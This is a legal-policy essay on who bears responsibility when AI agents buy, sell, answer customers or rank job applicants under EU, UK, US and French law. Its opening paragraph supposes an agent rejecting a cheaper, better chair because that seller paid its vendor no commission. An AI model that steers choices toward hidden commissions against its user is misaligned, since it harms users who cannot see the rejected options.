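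One possible solution is to give the vendor the duties of a human agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that a company supplying software to screen job applicants was the employers' agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues go further and argue that the companies behind consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty. They point out that a user may never see the options an agent rejected. Marta's log may show that her agent bought a chair for €50, but not that it rejected a better one for €35 because the seller of the cheaper chair paid the vendor no commission.

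### When the agent buys the wrong thing

If the clock purchase binds Marta, she may still be able to get her money back. The simplest remedy in the EU is the right to withdraw from a distance contract, normally within fourteen days and without giving a reason. It applies when a consumer buys from a trader. If the agent had bought the clock from a dealer in April, for Marta's living room, she could have sent it back. In August it was buying stock for resale, so she was no longer acting as a consumer and would have to rely on the dealer's goodwill. The right never covers purchases from a private seller.

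In the United States, a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments depends heavily on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limits on the consumer's loss as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other transfers, provided the consumer notifies the bank properly. These limits don't apply to payments the consumer authorised.

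Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that, under Regulation E, a consumer who gives an agent payment credentials presumptively authorises its transfers, even those beyond what the consumer intended. Under the consumer regulator's official interpretation, someone who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for whatever that person spends, even above an agreed amount, until the lender tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. If the same rule applies to agents, an American in Marta's position who paid $280 for the clock by debit card would lose all $280. If a thief had bought it with her card and she had reported this within two business days, she would lose at most $50.

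Credit cards offer a little more protection. Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, a cardholder can still dispute goods that were not delivered as agreed. That would help Marta if the clock arrived broken, but not if it worked and she had never wanted it.

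All of this is untested. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance from the regulator on whether software counts as a "person" to whom a consumer has given a card. CBA, the trade association for US consumer banks, also says it is uncertain how the rules apply to agents. Banks, however, worry about greater liability, and the lawyer John Lande warned in January that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E (Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*). Goodwin's reading looks stronger on the wording of the regulation, because an unauthorised transfer must come from somebody other than the consumer. If the agent is only Marta's instrument, the payment is her own, and if it resembles a relative with her card, she authorised the payment by handing the card over.

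According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules also makes cardholders responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider". These providers must obtain the cardholder's consent, put an expiry date on payment instructions, follow only the criteria the cardholder has set, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa added no separate procedure for disputes about agents. Its rules do not override the statutory limits, but they show who the industry expects to bear the losses.

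In the United Kingdom, payment providers generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent, but it is unclear when an agent's purchase falls outside the customer's consent. The Treasury asked in July 2026 whether the rules on consent and liability needed to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and it had published no response by mid-November.

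The European Commission's proposal is meant to prevent unwanted purchases. Under Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, as Chargeflow describes it, companies offering agents to consumers would have to let each consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a set price, or none. If the company earns a fee for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation whatever the setting. The consumer would keep all other consumer rights.

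This division of work is sensible because only the vendor can build the settings and only the user knows what she wants to buy. If the final text protects only people acting as consumers, the proposal would have the same limit as the right of withdrawal, and Marta would have a legal right to a confirmation setting for her own furniture but not for her chairs. A vendor would probably build one product for both. Some vendors already require more than the proposal would. The ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, has users approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID.

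### Is the line arbitrary?

The person who collected Marta's old table in April and the person who received a chair in July dealt with the same software, working under the same limits, and a false description would have harmed both equally. Nor do the sums explain the difference between a private seller and a trader, since Marta becomes a trader for €133 a month while someone whose agent sells an inherited painting for €50,000 is a private seller.

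Defenders of the line reply that traders can absorb the cost of legal duties and should expect to have them. Marta's figures partly support the point about cost. If insurance, advice and record-keeping cost €600 a year, that would add a little over €8 to the cost of each of her 72 chairs, and she would still make about €1,000. For eight pieces of old furniture, which sold for €80 each on average, the same expense would come to €75 apiece, so duties with a high fixed cost would make an occasional private sale pointless.

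The argument is much weaker for burdens that grow with each deal. If Marta spends ten minutes checking each deal, the eight furniture sales take her 80 minutes, while a month of reselling takes two hours. She can easily spare the 80 minutes. The burden may therefore be a good reason to exempt private sellers from paperwork and insurance, but not from checking what their agent has agreed to.

The point about expectations was stronger before agents. People who rented a shop or filled a van with stock knew that they were going into business. Marta sent one instruction, and the agent could have suggested it. A test that weighs several factors gives her little warning, because a court applies it afterwards. A numerical threshold would be clearer. EU tax rules already require online platforms to report sellers who make at least thirty sales or earn more than €2,000 in a year, and Marta would pass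 €2,000 in August. But a fixed number would also catch an heir who sells forty pieces from a parent's house. Recent Developments in European Consumer Law took the Advocate General's opinion in *Kamenova* as a reason for legislators to be cautious about strict thresholds.

Commercial purpose is a better basis for a seller's duties to buyers than for a duty to supervise an agent. The right of withdrawal and the duty to inform buyers exist because a professional seller usually knows more and can plan for returns, so it makes sense for them to begin when Marta goes into business. Her ability to check an agent depends on the log, the limit and the stop button, which the vendor supplied in March. If her duty to use them began only in the summer, it would begin just as twelve deals a month made it harder to perform. It would also depend on her becoming a business, which she might not notice. The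 marketplace already counts her sales for the tax authorities, so it is better placed to notice and could warn her.

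## An employee who uses a personal agent for work

Marta worked for herself, so the only question was when her private selling became a business. An employee who uses a personal agent to do their job is clearly acting professionally, so they cannot rely on the personal-use exemption. It is harder to say whether the law should treat the agent as the employee's or the employer's.

Suppose Hugo answers customers' emails for a company in Lille that installs and repairs boilers. He pays €20 a month for an agent and connects it to his work mailbox, where it can read years of correspondence and send replies in his name. The agent makes two mistakes. When a customer reports a fault code, it tells her to top up the water and leave the boiler running, although the company's manual says to switch it off. The boiler leaks, ruining her kitchen floor and the ceiling of the neighbour below. A few days later,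 the agent sends another woman's file to a customer with the same surname. The file contains the woman's bank details and a note that her lung disease makes it dangerous for her to go without heating.

The company may have approved the agent in an email, Hugo's manager may have heard him talk about it and said nothing, or Hugo may have signed a policy that forbids staff to connect outside AI tools to company systems.

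| | Approval | Silence | Written ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer under the AI Act | The company | Probably the company | Arguably Hugo |
| Controller of the customers' data | The company | The company | Very probably the company |
| Who answers to the customers | The company | The company | The company, in almost every case |
| Who can read the agent's log and stop it | Hugo | Hugo | Hugo |

### Whose authority

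If the company approved the agent, the company is the deployer under the European Commission's reading of "authority". Hugo is not a separate deployer, even though he pays for the subscription.

The case is less clear when the company has said nothing about the agent, because nobody there made a decision. Still, a manager who knows about the agent, could stop it and benefits from the faster replies has accepted it in practice. A regulator would probably say that the company took responsibility by letting the use continue. But the Act has no rule on tolerated use, and it is uncertain whether a colleague's knowledge would count if no manager knew.

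If the company had banned the agent, Hugo chose the system, set its permissions and ignored his employer's instructions. He is a natural person using an AI system under his own authority for professional purposes, so on a literal reading of the definition he is the deployer. That currently has little consequence for him. But suppose that in 2028 a recruiter at the same company secretly uses a personal agent to rank job applicants. The recruiter would then be responsible for human oversight, probably with nobody else to carry it out. Nobody would have a duty to tell workers about the system, because that duty applies only to deployers who are employers. A court might avoid this result by holding that the company's authority over its staff and systems extends to any AI system staff use at work, which would make the company the deployer of a system it had prohibited.

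### Whose customer data

The answer is firmer under data protection law. The GDPR defines the controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, presumes that an organisation controls any processing its employees do as part of its activities. In its example, a company is the controller even though its marketing department chooses the customers, data and channels for a campaign with considerable independence.

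The exception is an employee who decides to use personal data for their own purposes and so unlawfully exceeds their authority. The EDPB's example is someone who uses the data to set up a company. If Hugo had told his agent to copy the customer list for his own repair business, he would be the controller of that copy.

Answering the company's customers is different, even with a forbidden tool. National Law Review's *What's New EDPB's Draft Guidelines Controllers and Processors under GDPR Part 4* gives a broader summary of the board's 2020 draft, in which anyone who processes data outside their role or authorisation is a third party. Under that wording, the ban might make Hugo a third party. But the final guidelines tie the exception to the employee's own purposes, and Hugo is acting for the company's. He chose the software, but the board regards that choice as a detail that need not make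 someone a controller. The best argument for treating him as one is that he also gave an outside vendor access to the data, which is a more important decision, but that probably isn't enough to displace the presumption.

As controller, the company needs a contract with any firm that processes the data on its behalf, and the EDPB expects the company to examine the service and actively approve it. Hugo's subscription is a contract between him and the vendor, so even the company that approved his agent has probably broken the law if its manager merely wrote "fine by me". It should have moved the agent to a business account on terms it had checked.

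Article 32 of the GDPR also requires a controller to adopt security measures that suit the risk and to take steps to ensure that people acting under its authority process personal data only on its instructions. A written ban is one such step. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a data breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate. A company would find that difficult if its policy forbids outside tools but its mail server accepts them.

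The ban may make it harder to report breaches. A controller must normally report a risky breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Hugo is likely to learn about the misdirected file first, and he could lose his job if he mentions it.

### Who pays the customer

The customer with the ruined floor has a contract with the company, so the company is liable to her for bad service whichever tool Hugo used. In France she would normally have to sue under that contract. Her neighbour has no contract with the company and depends on the rules that make employers liable for wrongs their employees commit, known in common-law countries as vicarious liability.

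In England, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong if it is closely connected with the work they are employed to do. A ban does not necessarily break that connection. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to let children help on their rounds. One milkman let a thirteen-year-old help anyway and injured him by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the dairy liable because the boy was helping to deliver its milk. The ban limited how the milkman did his job, and breaking it did not take him outside that job. The same reasoning applies to Hugo's emails.

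*WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) marks the limit of an employer's vicarious liability. Unlike Hugo, who was only trying to empty his inbox, an internal auditor with a grudge against the supermarket published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta.

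Vicarious liability requires that the employee committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one, so the neighbour would have to show that Hugo was careless, for instance by letting the agent send safety advice he had not read. That is fairly easy if he connected the agent despite a ban. If the company had approved the agent and told him not to bother checking its replies, Hugo may have done nothing wrong, and the neighbour would do better to sue the company for its own negligence.

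French law is more generous to victims. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes employers liable for damage their employees cause in the functions for which they are employed. Since a 1988 decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the employer avoids liability only if the employee acted outside those functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to the job. The ban shows at most that Hugo lacked authorisation, which is only one of the three conditions, so the company pays.

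Hugo himself is well protected. In *Costedoat* (2000), a case about a helicopter pilot whose herbicide drifted onto neighbouring land, the same court held that employees who stay within the limits of their assigned task are not personally liable to third parties. A claimant could argue that using a forbidden tool exceeds those limits. English law has no such immunity, but claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, which is more likely to be insured. A French company normally cannot recover the compensation it pays from Hugo unless he intended to harm the company, but it may be able to dismiss him.

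The customer whose file went astray can claim compensation from the company as controller if she proves that she suffered damage. Blaming Hugo would not help the company. In *juris* (C-741/21), decided in 2024, a lawyer kept receiving marketing letters from a legal-database company after he had objected to them. The Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing out that someone acting under its authority failed to follow instructions.

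France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) discuss this kind of error in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). They use an email to the wrong recipient as an example of a failure whose origin is hard to trace, and they expect the ordinary French rules on fault, liability for things, contract and defective products to apply. Those rules may let the company pass some of the cost to the agent's vendor, but the company would not have the contract that a business customer would have had.

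### What staff must be taught

Hugo might have read the agent's replies more carefully if someone had explained how it could go wrong. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The measures had to take account of what those people already knew and how they would use the system.

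In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with a call for governments and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy. In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council kept a duty on companies but weakened it. According to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, rather than a purely voluntary model. A company that gave Hugo sensible training would have complied even if he had learned nothing from it.

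The duty falls on deployers, so it may not apply to a company that bans AI and uses none. Its staff could then be the least prepared for the AI tools they use in secret. Data protection law partly closes this gap, because the EDPB expects controllers, whether or not they use AI, to train and inform employees so that they do not misuse personal data.

### How often it happens

The best evidence on unapproved use comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey, Ward and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries conducted for the University of Melbourne and KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of employees using AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as uploading company information to public tools. Some 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output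 as their own work. Only about 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

The last figure suggests that Hugo's silent manager is a more typical employer than the one with the written ban. It also means that much risky use breaks no rule, so it would not appear in a count of violations. But people may be reluctant to admit to breaking rules, even in a survey.

Microsoft reported higher numbers in October 2025. In its survey of about 2,000 UK employees, 71% had used consumer AI tools at work without their employer's approval, and 51% did so every week. The most common of the listed uses was drafting or answering workplace messages, at 49%. Microsoft has an interest in the result because it sells approved tools to employers, and the 71% includes people who had used such a tool only once.

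Both surveys asked about AI tools in general. They are evidence that employees readily go around their employers, but they don't measure how many have connected an agent. Somebody who pastes a customer's email into a chatbot discloses one message and still has to send the reply, while Hugo's agent has access to the whole mailbox and sends the replies itself.

### What data protection authorities said in 2026

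Three European authorities published papers on agents in 2026, and all of them hold the organisation responsible. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that organisations do not fully control how agents behave, but reasons that they still control whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. This reasoning works for a company that approved Hugo's agent, but a company that banned it chose not to deploy it and still has the agent in its mailbox.

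The ICO recognises that employees who try out agents in their daily work may soon be processing personal information in ways that nobody anticipated. A data protection officer, who monitors an organisation's compliance, will find it even harder to follow agents that staff start for one task and then discard. The ICO suggests setting clear limits for staff who use agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out that the ICO does not present its report as formal guidance.

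In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, calls what Hugo did "BYOAgentic", for "Build Your Own Agentic", after the older problem of staff bringing their own phones to work. Agent-building tools are now so easy to use that unqualified employees may deploy an agent outside the organisation's policies and underestimate the consequences because it seems to work. The AEPD regards introducing an agent as redesigning a business process, which should involve the managers responsible for the work, for IT and for quality, and the data protection officer where appropriate.

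The AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the person who was supposed to supervise an agent. That person needs clearly assigned and limited responsibility, and their supervision cannot replace the controller's own diligence in choosing and designing the system. A company that approved Hugo's agent on condition that he "check everything" would make this mistake if it gave him neither time nor training to do so.

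The French paper, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l'IA et du numérique publient* dates to 20 July, covers agents' memory in more detail. An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and documents may consult far more than a task requires, then keep it in memory or pass it to other services. CNIL and CIANum observe that a user who deletes a sensitive file may not be able to tell whether the agent has deleted it too. When Hugo left his job, the company could close his mailbox, but its customers' data might remain in a private account that the company cannot open. The company would still have to answer any customer who asked for that data to be erased.

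### Power without sight

The company can forbid the agent, cut off its access and discipline Hugo, but it may never learn that the agent exists, because emails the agent sends through Hugo's login look like his. Only Hugo can read the agent's log, narrow its permissions or stop it halfway through a task. But he cannot negotiate with the vendor on the company's behalf, and he cannot afford to compensate a customer for a flooded kitchen, let alone hundreds of customers for a leak of the whole mailbox.

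One remedy would be to require employers to provide an approved tool. When an agent runs on a company account, the company can read its log, an administrator can set its permissions and a contract covers its use. If Hugo had one, he would have less reason to pay for his own. But in the Microsoft survey, only 28% of those using unapproved tools cited the lack of an alternative from their employer, while 41% cited being used to the tools in private life. A general duty would also force a six-person firm to buy software it may reasonably not want. The better rule is to require approved agents only from employers that expect their staff to use them.

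Access controls are the stronger remedy because they do not depend on anyone's honesty. Common business email systems let an administrator block outside applications until the company approves them. This block would have stopped Hugo's agent from connecting in the usual way, without anyone having to read his messages. It costs little, and Article 32 of the GDPR arguably already requires it for a mailbox full of bank details and notes on customers' health.

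It would not stop every agent. As the AEPD notes, some agents can see the user's screen and control the cursor, which gives them the same access as the person at the computer. To catch one of these, the company would have to restrict what staff install on their computers or closely monitor what they do there. Hugo could also run his agent on his own laptop if the company lets staff read email from home. The AEPD also warns that the logs kept to supervise agents can turn into excessive surveillance of employees, which is a good reason not to demand perfect detection.

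That leaves agents the employer could not reasonably have discovered. For these, notice is a sensible trigger for the employer's duties, because a company cannot review a log or report an incident for an agent it knows nothing about. Once a manager hears of the agent, the company should have to approve it properly or shut it down. Hugo's manager could then no longer leave the question open by staying silent. But if only actual knowledge counted, an employer's safest policy would be never to ask. The trigger should therefore include what a reasonably careful employer would have noticed, such as an unfamiliar application in the list of those connected to its mail server. After the Melbourne survey, an employer of any size would struggle to argue that it had no reason to look.

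Not all of an employer's responsibilities should depend on whether it knew about the agent. Employers have to put access controls in place before they know of any particular agent, and a customer with a flooded kitchen should not receive less compensation because the manager was unaware of the one involved. The French and English rules on employers' liability usually would not reduce her compensation for that reason.

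Hugo can reasonably be required to tell the company about the agent before connecting it, and to stop it and report what happened when something goes wrong, since he is able to do both. The duty to report will work only if reporting is safer for him than hiding the mistake. An employer that promises not to dismiss anyone who reports a misdirected file the same day weakens its ban somewhat, but it has a much better chance of warning the customer in time.

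## A small firm that builds on another company's model

Unlike Hugo's employer, which never chose the agent in its mailbox, a firm that builds agents for sale chooses almost everything about them except the underlying model. That model provides most of the agents' capability and belongs to another company.

Suppose Velling, a three-person firm in Utrecht, sells a recruitment agent to a hundred small hotels for €150 a month each, or €180,000 a year. The agent collects job applications from a hotel's mailbox, scores each one against the job description, ranks the candidates, and drafts the invitations and rejections. A hotel manager presses a button to send them. Velling pays about €12,000 a year for API access to the large language model that produces the scores. If each hotel receives 300 applications a year, the agent ranks 30,000 candidates a year.

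### Why Velling is the provider

*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent and the model inside it can have different providers under the AI Act. The model developer has duties for the model. Velling wrote the software that connects the model to the mailbox, decided how to score applications, and markets the agent under its own name, so it is the provider of the AI system. Each hotel is a deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority to fill its vacancies.

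Velling would still be the provider even if a freelancer had written all the code, because the definition includes companies that have a system developed for them. Velling could also train the bought-in model further, for instance on examples of good and bad applications. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, it would generally become a provider of the model as well only if this training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than a firm of three will use.

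### Why ranking applicants is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Velling's agent does both. Having the hotel manager make the final decision would not exempt the agent under draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change what the system is for. High-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Splitting the agent into a reader, a scorer and a letter-writer would not exempt it either, since the draft assesses connected systems as a whole when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

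Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider rebut the high-risk classification if its system does not materially influence the decision, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people cannot use this exception, as Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) points out. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers automated evaluation of a person's performance at work, and a score for how well someone would run a reception desk easily fits that definition. An agent that only scheduled interviews might qualify for the exception, but Velling would still have to document why and register the system.

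### What Velling must do

From December 2027, Velling must meet the requirements for high-risk systems before it supplies the agent. It can do some of this work alone, but much of the rest depends on a model developer for whom it is a very small customer.

| Velling's duty | What it can do alone | What it needs from the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test accuracy | Run invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, sex or name | Known weaknesses of the model and notice of changes |
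| Check the quality of data | Examine its own test data and training examples | Information about training data that Velling will never see |
| Make logging possible | Record each score, the version that produced it and the manager's decision | The exact version of the model in use |
| Design for human oversight | Let managers see the original application, change the order and stop the agent | Evidence of how far to trust the model's explanations |
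| Write technical documentation and instructions | Describe its own software and its limits | Documentation of the model |
| Monitor the agent after sale and report serious incidents | Collect complaints from the hotels | Help in finding the cause |

For recruitment systems, the provider assesses its own compliance without needing an outside body's approval. Velling signs a declaration, adds the EU's CE marking and registers the agent in a public database. It must also run a quality management system and keep its documentation for ten years.

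Article 25(4), which covers the table's last column, requires a written agreement between Velling and any company whose model, tools or services it builds into the agent. The agreement must set out what information, technical access and other help Velling will get. The 2026 amendments explicitly added suppliers of AI models to this paragraph. The European Commission's AI Office may publish free, voluntary template contract terms, which would help Velling because a large model developer is unlikely to negotiate with a customer worth €12,000 a year. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. Velling would therefore still need an agreement if it downloaded such a model instead of renting one, even though the developer may not know Velling is using it.

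A model can also change after Velling has tested it. Suppose the developer replaces the version behind the API, and the agent starts to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment. Velling has changed nothing, but its assessment now describes a different agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Velling can reduce the problem by using a fixed version and repeating its tests before it moves to a new one, but it can't prevent the developer from retiring the old version.

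### Relief for small firms

The Act makes some allowance for firms like Velling. Small and medium-sized companies get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the testing of new systems. They may also submit simplified technical documentation, and the smallest may simplify parts of their quality management system. The 2026 amendments extended several of these concessions to somewhat larger companies.

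The biggest difference between large and small companies is the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small company's limit is the lower of the two, so Velling could be fined at most €5,400.

These concessions reduce the paperwork and the fines but leave the substantive requirements on risk, logs, oversight and accuracy unchanged. Keeping those requirements seems right for an agent that ranks 30,000 people a year, most of whom will never hear of Velling. But a serious test for bias may cost more than the maximum fine of €5,400. The authorities' power to take a non-compliant agent off the market gives a firm with one product a much stronger incentive to comply.

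The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. Velling could qualify by selling its agent before that date, but an agent that moves to a new model every few months would probably soon lose the exemption.

### How a firm becomes a provider of somebody else's system

Velling built its agent, so it is a provider under the ordinary definition. Article 25(1) covers companies that become providers of systems they did not build. This happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

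| Facts | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Velling builds a recruitment agent and sells it to a hotel | Velling | The hotel |
| Velling builds one only to choose its own fourth employee | Velling | Velling |
| Velling buys a finished recruitment agent to choose its fourth employee | The vendor | Velling |
| Velling puts its name on another vendor's recruitment agent and sells it | Velling, subject to its contract with the vendor | The hotel |
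| Velling resells a general office agent as a recruitment tool | Velling | The hotel |
| A hotel ranks applicants with a general office agent whose vendor consistently rules this out | The hotel | The hotel |
| A hotel does the same with an agent whose vendor presents it as suitable for any task | The vendor, under the Commission's draft | The hotel |

Building an agent for internal use does not exempt a firm from a provider's duties, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. Velling would have the duties of both provider and deployer for an agent that might rank forty people once. If it bought the same tool, it would have only the deployer's duties. The difference is reasonable to the extent that Velling can test and redesign what it built, but it gives a small employer a good reason to buy instead.

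Rebranding is harder to defend as a reason to shift responsibility. Under Article 25(2), the original supplier is no longer treated as the provider once Velling puts its name on the system. Responsibility may then pass from a vendor that knows how the system works to three people who put their logo on it. Article 25(1) allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, and a careful reseller would insist on such a contract. It is unclear how far it would protect Velling if the vendor failed to perform the duties it had kept.

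Someone who modifies Velling's own agent can also replace Velling as its provider. If a hotel group's IT manager added a module that scores video interviews, the group would probably become the provider of the modified agent, because Velling's assessment is unlikely to have foreseen that change.

### When a customer repurposes a general agent

Els runs a 25-room hotel in Maastricht and uses a general office agent for email and bookkeeping. In May she tells it to rank sixty applicants for a receptionist job. The agent spends one afternoon on the task Velling's product was built for.

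The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its purpose, so a user who puts it to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. That is a natural reading of the article, but it does not fit the Act's definition.

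The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from that definition. If a vendor presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable, so the system is high-risk from the start. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose examples or advertising promote that use. The vendor must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

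Whether Els is a provider or a deployer therefore depends on documents she has probably never read. If the vendor's website shows the agent sorting CVs, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and she is its deployer. If every page excludes recruitment, she made the system high-risk by changing its purpose, so she is the provider. To fill one vacancy, she would then have to assess the system's conformity, write technical documentation and register it.

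Vendors can fairly object that the draft attributes to them uses they merely failed to exclude. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the draft repeats that distinction but then treats some foreseeable uses as intended. A court might accept the Commission's reading for a vendor that advertises an agent for "every task in your business", but reject it for one that said nothing about hiring. Still, the practical case for the Commission's view is strong, because a vendor can build suitable logs, tests and review screens once for all its customers, while Els can build none of them.

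The draft may also encourage vendors to exclude recruitment everywhere while their agents keep ranking applicants for anyone who asks. Because the agent processes the instruction itself, it could recognise a request to rank job applicants and refuse, or warn Els about the obligations she would be taking on. If the rules recognised an exclusion only when the vendor took reasonable steps to enforce it, people like her would not become providers by accident.

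The guidelines are not yet final. The consultation closed on 23 July, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In May the Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when each of the three routes to becoming a provider applies. Neither set of guidelines will bind the courts.

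### What the first provider must hand over

Els could not do a provider's work without help from the company that made the agent. Article 25(2) has always required the first provider to cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendments, which appear in the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 25*, specify what this involves. Where relevant, the first provider must supply technical documentation good enough to check compliance with a provider's duties, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

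These additions are useful because a list of known failures would show a new provider where to look first, and test access would let it repeatedly compare the scores of two nearly identical applicants. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure between companies can solve the problem of responsibility scattered along a supply chain, and argue that agents widen the gaps in what each party knows. For example, even a complete set of documents would be of little use to Els, who runs a hotel.

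She would probably not receive them anyway. The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes Els the provider therefore also removes her right to the first provider's help.

This is defensible when a company deliberately ignores the exclusion to sell a product, since otherwise any vendor could have to support uses it had prohibited. It is much harsher on a customer who did not know that ranking applicants was different from sorting invoices.

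The exception is also carelessly worded, because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. On a literal reading, a vendor that forbids high-risk use would remain a provider alongside Els, while one that allows it would be released. The rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documentation, so a court would probably limit it to those duties. The Article 25 guidelines would be a good place to settle this.

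### What model developers' policies and contracts pass down

Model developers set their own rules long before a regulator becomes involved. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, lists CV screening as a high-risk use. It requires a qualified person to review the output and the business to disclose that it uses AI. These requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses.

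Velling cannot review anybody's hiring decisions, so it has to pass a rule like OpenAI's on to the hotels, which it can do through its contract and the design of the agent. The button that sends the letters technically satisfies the policy, but a manager can use it to approve fifty-five rejections in two seconds. A better design would require the manager to open at least some of the applications that the agent ranked low. The AI Act supports this approach by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

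These policies affect which model a firm can sensibly buy. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a Clifford Chance lawyer said that the most advanced buyers already examine acceptable use policies when they negotiate licences. She added that the Act contains very little about the contract between a provider and its deployers, which allocates most of the financial risk.

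Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how standard technology contracts leave that risk with the customer. Suppliers often provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, and many tell customers not to rely on its output. They promise to cover third-party claims only in narrow cases, usually about intellectual property. They exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, cap their remaining liability at the fees the customer paid, and make the customer responsible for legal compliance. Many contracts also give the customer no right to see logs, suspend the agent in real time or get the supplier's help in an investigation.

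Velling both buys and sells under such contracts. Suppose an update to the model leads the agent to mark down applicants over fifty, and rejected applicants sue several hotels. If Velling uses the standard terms, each hotel can recover at most one year's fees, €1,800, from Velling. Velling's claim against the model developer is capped at €12,000, or €120 for each of its hundred customers. The hotels lose the most, though they could not have detected the fault without testing the agent, and the model developer loses the least, though it made the faulty change.

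Clifford Chance notes that some jurisdictions do not let suppliers use a contract to exclude certain liabilities, such as for personal injury caused by negligence. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require Velling to give its hotels instructions, logging and a way to stop the agent, whatever the terms of its contract. Compensation is harder to secure. Clifford Chance recommends negotiating higher liability caps for high-value agents, but acknowledges that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to. It advises them to limit what the agent may do and require human review of important decisions. For example, a hotel might let the agent summarise applications but not reject anyone.

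### Defective agents and excluded losses

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives an injured person a claim that no contract can exclude. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

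The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Its preamble states that a provider of an AI system under the AI Act should count as a manufacturer. Anyone who has a product made and markets it under their own name also counts as one, which would include Velling if it only rebranded another vendor's agent. So does a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and a court could well regard the bought-in model as a component.

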